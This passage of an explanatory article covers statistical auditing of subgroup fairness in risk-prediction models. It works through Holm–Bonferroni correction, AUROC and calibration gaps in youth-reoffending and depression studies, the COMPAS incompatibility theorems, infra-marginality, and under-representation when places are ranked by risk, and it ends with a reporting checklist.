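With 41 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴¹, or 88%. Sutariya and Petersen use the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which keeps this chance at or below 5%. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

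Suppose four tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.200. Their limits are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The two smallest p-values are below their limits and the third is not, so the audit reports two differences. The simpler Bonferroni correction applies the limit of 0.0125 to all four, so the audit would report only one.

### Young offenders in Catalonia

Petersen and colleagues applied their methods to data on 4,652 young people in Catalonia who had taken part in an educational programme after a conviction. The model predicted whether they would reoffend within five years, and 34% did. The test set was a fifth of the data, about 930 people. Combinations of sex, age, area of origin and province gave 41 groups with at least 100 test cases each.

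Overall, AUROC was above 0.7 and the debiased calibration error was below 0.05. But the intervals for the smaller groups were so wide that Petersen and colleagues considered it nearly impossible to judge fairness reliably.

By the formula behind Newcombe's interval, an AUROC of 0.70 in a group of 100 with 34 positive cases has a standard error of 0.055. The gap between two such groups has a standard error of 0.078, so a single test could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.22 or more. Correcting for 41 tests raises that threshold to about 0.32. The audit would usually miss the problem even if the model ranked one of the groups no better than chance, because that group's AUROC of 0.50 would be only 0.20 below the other's.

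Petersen and colleagues conclude that representing every group in the test data is at least as important as representing it in the training data.

### Depression in a national registry

Their second study, which had far more data, predicted depression diagnoses from demographic information in a national registry. It used one cohort of about 240,000 people for training and another for validation and testing. Combining up to three attributes gave 886 groups with at least 2,000 test cases each.

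AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.75 across the 886 groups. In a group of 2,000, half of them positive, the standard error at an AUROC of 0.70 is 0.012. If every group were that small and had the same true AUROC, chance would produce a range of about 0.07 between the highest and the lowest. The observed range of 0.15 is too wide for chance alone to explain.

Case mix could explain much of the gap, so the gap alone does not show that the model served some groups badly. The attributes that defined the groups, such as income, education and living alone, were also inputs to the model, so it had fewer differences to use when ranking people within a group.

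The calibration error was below 0.01 overall but clearly higher in some groups, most of them small. These figures apply to a sample with equal numbers of people with and without a diagnosis. Because Petersen and colleagues sampled by outcome and not by group, one odds correction should apply to every group, but it also changes the size of the errors. Suppose 55% of a group's members with a score of 0.50 had a diagnosis. In a population with a base rate of 2%, the corrected score would be 2.0% and the true frequency 2.4%. The gap falls from 5 percentage points to 0.4, although the true frequency is still more than a fifth higher than the score. The audit would have to measure calibration again on a sample with the population's base rate.

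### Equal AUROC does not mean equal errors

Two groups can have the same AUROC but different error rates at the same threshold. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, a model that detects an enlarged heart had an AUROC of 0.86 both for all patients and for Black patients. At a threshold of 0.5, its sensitivity was 47% overall and 60% for Black patients, and its specificity was 94% overall and 89% for Black patients. The paper's accuracy figures imply base rates of very roughly 15% overall and 20% among Black patients. If the scores were calibrated, a higher base rate would lower the share of positive cases missed and raise the false positive rate, which matches the differences here.

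The chest X-ray study by Sutariya and Petersen shows a similar pattern, with racial groups differing significantly in specificity but not in AUROC. In that study, a false positive was a patient with disease whom the model marked as healthy. The test set had 1,757 images from five racial groups, about 350 per group.

The lack of a significant difference in AUROC is weak evidence that the AUROCs were equal. Each group had about 35 images without disease and over 300 with disease. In such a group, the standard error would be about 0.04 for an AUROC of 0.80, but about 0.026 for a specificity of 0.70, which depends only on the images with disease. The study was therefore better able to detect gaps in specificity than in AUROC.

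In Sutariya and Petersen's skin-lesion study, accuracy differed significantly between groups, but AUROC did not. They attribute the accuracy differences mainly to base rates. If a model detects 60% of positive cases and has a specificity of 0.95 in every group, its accuracy is 0.947 at a base rate of 1% and 0.915 at 10%. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure for comparing groups with different base rates. The study's model was also very poorly calibrated overall, which neither accuracy nor AUROC would have shown.

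### What the incompatibility theorems rule out

A dispute about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, made error rates a central issue in fairness research. In 2016, ProPublica reported that among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled high-risk. Defenders of the tool replied that its scores were calibrated for both groups. Two theorems show why both findings could be true.

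Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider three conditions:

- the scores are calibrated within each group
- positive cases have the same average score in both groups
- negative cases have the same average score in both groups

They prove that all three can hold only if the groups have the same base rate or the model predicts every outcome perfectly. A short calculation shows why. Let a be the average score of positive cases and b that of negative cases. In a calibrated group, the mean score equals the base rate, so π = π·a + (1 − π)·b. Rearranging gives

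b = π/(1 − π) × (1 − a).

If two groups have different base rates but the same a and b, the equation can hold for both only when a is 1 and b is 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that if the three conditions nearly hold, the base rates must be nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers decisions at a threshold instead of scores. The formula for precision can be rearranged as

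FPR = π/(1 − π) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR.

If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless all alarms are correct or all are false. Among the 6,150 defendants Chouldechova analysed, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If precision were 0.65 and the true positive rate 0.60 in both groups, the false positive rate would be 34% for black defendants and 21% for white defendants.

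Neither theorem rules out a model that is calibrated and has the same AUROC in every group. They also don't rule out calibrated scores that lead to decisions with equal error rates across groups.

### Calibrated scores with equal error rates

*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) applies calibration to the scores and equal error rates to the decisions. Petersen and colleagues agree that the two criteria are compatible, and attribute the common belief that they conflict to a misreading of the theorems.

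The medical test from earlier is an example. In the group with a base rate of 0.5, its calibrated scores are 0.89 for a positive result and 0.18 for a negative one. In the group with a base rate of 0.1, they are 0.47 and 0.02. A threshold of 0.3 flags exactly the people with a positive result, so both groups have a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%. Precision still differs, at 0.89 and 0.47, as Chouldechova's equation implies. At a threshold of 0.5, the error rates differ too, because the model flags nobody in the group with the lower base rate.

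Reich and Vijaykumar prove that calibrated scores can produce a given set of decisions at threshold t if and only if, in each group, the share of positive cases is at least t among those flagged and below t among the rest. One way to construct such scores is to give each flagged person their group's precision, and each unflagged person the share of positives among the unflagged people in their group. They also show that more informative features make the conditions easier to meet.

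But requiring equal error rates usually makes decisions worse. In the earlier example with the ROC curve FPR = TPR⁴ and base rates of 0.5 and 0.1, the best decisions at a threshold of 0.5 find 63% of positive cases in one group and 30% in the other. If the groups are the same size and must have equal error rates, the best common choice finds 47.5% of positive cases in each, with a false positive rate of 5%.

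| Group's base rate | Net benefit of the best decisions | Net benefit with equal error rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.236 | 0.212 |
| 0.1 | 0.023 | 0.002 |

Both groups are worse off. In the group with the higher base rate, the model no longer flags some people whose risk is above 50%. In the other group, it flags people whose risk is below 50%, which cancels nearly all the benefit.

### Whether to judge fairness by error rates

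Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that such drawbacks make equal error rates a poor standard. In their view, fairness usually means treating people with the same risk alike, which a single risk threshold does. Error rates also depend on how many people are far above or below the threshold, so they can differ between groups even when everyone faces the same standard. This problem is known as infra-marginality.

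Corbett-Davies and Goel fitted a model of violent reoffending to the Florida data. Its AUROC was 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, but at a threshold of 25% the false positive rate was much higher for black defendants. The base rates also differed, with 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants rearrested for violence. Equalising the false positive rates would require thresholds of 31% for black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The paper gives these two thresholds the other way round, but raising a threshold lowers the false positive rate.) Discarding information about black defendants until their AUROC fell to 0.57 would also equalise the rates, but it would help nobody.

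An expanded version by Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) adds a medical example. If doctors screen everyone with a diabetes risk of at least 1.5%, the false positive rate is 79% for Asian Americans and 67% for white Americans. The rates differ because a larger share of Asian Americans are at risk. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that doctors could equalise the rates only by screening some people at relatively low risk and leaving out others at higher risk.

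The case for comparing error rates rests on the harm to people who are misclassified. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that negative cases in the group with higher scores have done nothing to deserve those scores. Chouldechova calculates that if a high-risk label adds a fixed penalty to a sentence, the average penalty for people who would not reoffend differs between two groups by that penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the rates are 34% and 21% and the label adds a year, the difference is about a month and a half.

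Whether one threshold for everyone is justified depends largely on who is harmed and who benefits. People accept the chance of an unnecessary diabetes test for the sake of their own health, so a single threshold serves each person's interests. Detention harms the person detained, while other people benefit from any crime it prevents. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that most violent crime is committed by someone the victim knows, so the benefits mostly stay within the defendant's community. This may justify the policy for a community as a whole, but the policy still harms detained defendants who would not have reoffended.

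Calibration is not enough either, as Corbett-Davies and Goel also stress. Suppose a bank scores applicants only by neighbourhood and ignores income and credit history. Its scores can be calibrated for every group, yet it may refuse nearly all the creditworthy applicants from a minority that lives mostly in neighbourhoods with high default rates. Comparing error rates across groups would reveal these refusals.

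An audit should therefore report error rates by group, but treat a gap as a reason to investigate, not as proof of unfairness. The most direct check is to compare observed risk across groups among people who score close to the threshold. If it differs, the groups face different standards. In the Florida data, about 55% of women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended, compared with about 65% of men, so judging both by the same score held women to a stricter standard. If the observed risks match, the auditor should ask whether better information about one group would reduce its errors.

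### Ranking by risk can leave a group out

When places are limited, people often fill them in order of risk. Petersen and colleagues show that this can under-represent a group even if the model predicts every true risk exactly. They compare each group's share of the places with its share of all positive cases. In their example, two equally large groups have base rates of 2/3 and 1/3, so the second group's target share of the places is 1/3.

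In a simple example, each group has 300 people, and a test is positive for 80% of positive cases and 20% of negative ones. In the group with the higher base rate, the 180 people who test positive have a risk of 0.89 and the 120 who test negative have a risk of 0.33. In the other group, the 120 who test positive have a risk of 0.67 and the 180 who test negative have a risk of 0.11.

| Places | To the group with base rate 2/3 | To the group with base rate 1/3 | Share of the group with base rate 1/3 |
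|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 180 | 0 | 0% |
| 300 | 180 | 120 | 40% |
| 420 | 300 | 120 | 29% |

With 180 places, the group with the lower base rate gets none, although 120 of its members have a risk of two in three. With 300 places it gets more than its target share, and with 420 it gets slightly less.

Petersen and colleagues summarise this with a measure called expected under-representation. They take a group's share of the people selected, divide it by the group's target share, cap the result at 1, and average over thresholds drawn from all the scores in the test set. Despite the name, a higher value means less under-representation. Here the measure is 0.90 for the group with the higher base rate and 0.67 for the other.

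A programme could reserve places in proportion to each group's positive cases, but with 180 places it would reach about 147 positive cases instead of 160. The risk scores cannot determine whether that reduction is justified, because the answer depends on values. Petersen and colleagues suggest giving decision-makers both the estimated risks and a separate suggested ranking. In the depression study, groups with a lower AUROC tended to get less extreme scores, so ranking by risk selected their members later. Better information about those groups might improve the predictions and increase the groups' share of the places.

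### What to report

- The intended use, the outcome as recorded, and which errors do the most harm.
- The groups, the minimum size, and each group's numbers of positive and negative cases.
- How the test set was sampled, including any balancing by outcome or group.
- For each group, a reliability diagram and a debiased calibration error, both with intervals.
- For each group, AUROC with its interval and an ROC curve that marks the threshold in use.
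- Every comparison tested, the complement used, the correction, and the smallest gap the test could reliably detect.
- For each group at the threshold in use, the share flagged, true and false positive rates, precision, and observed risk just above and below the threshold.
- If places are limited, each group's share of the places and of the positive cases.
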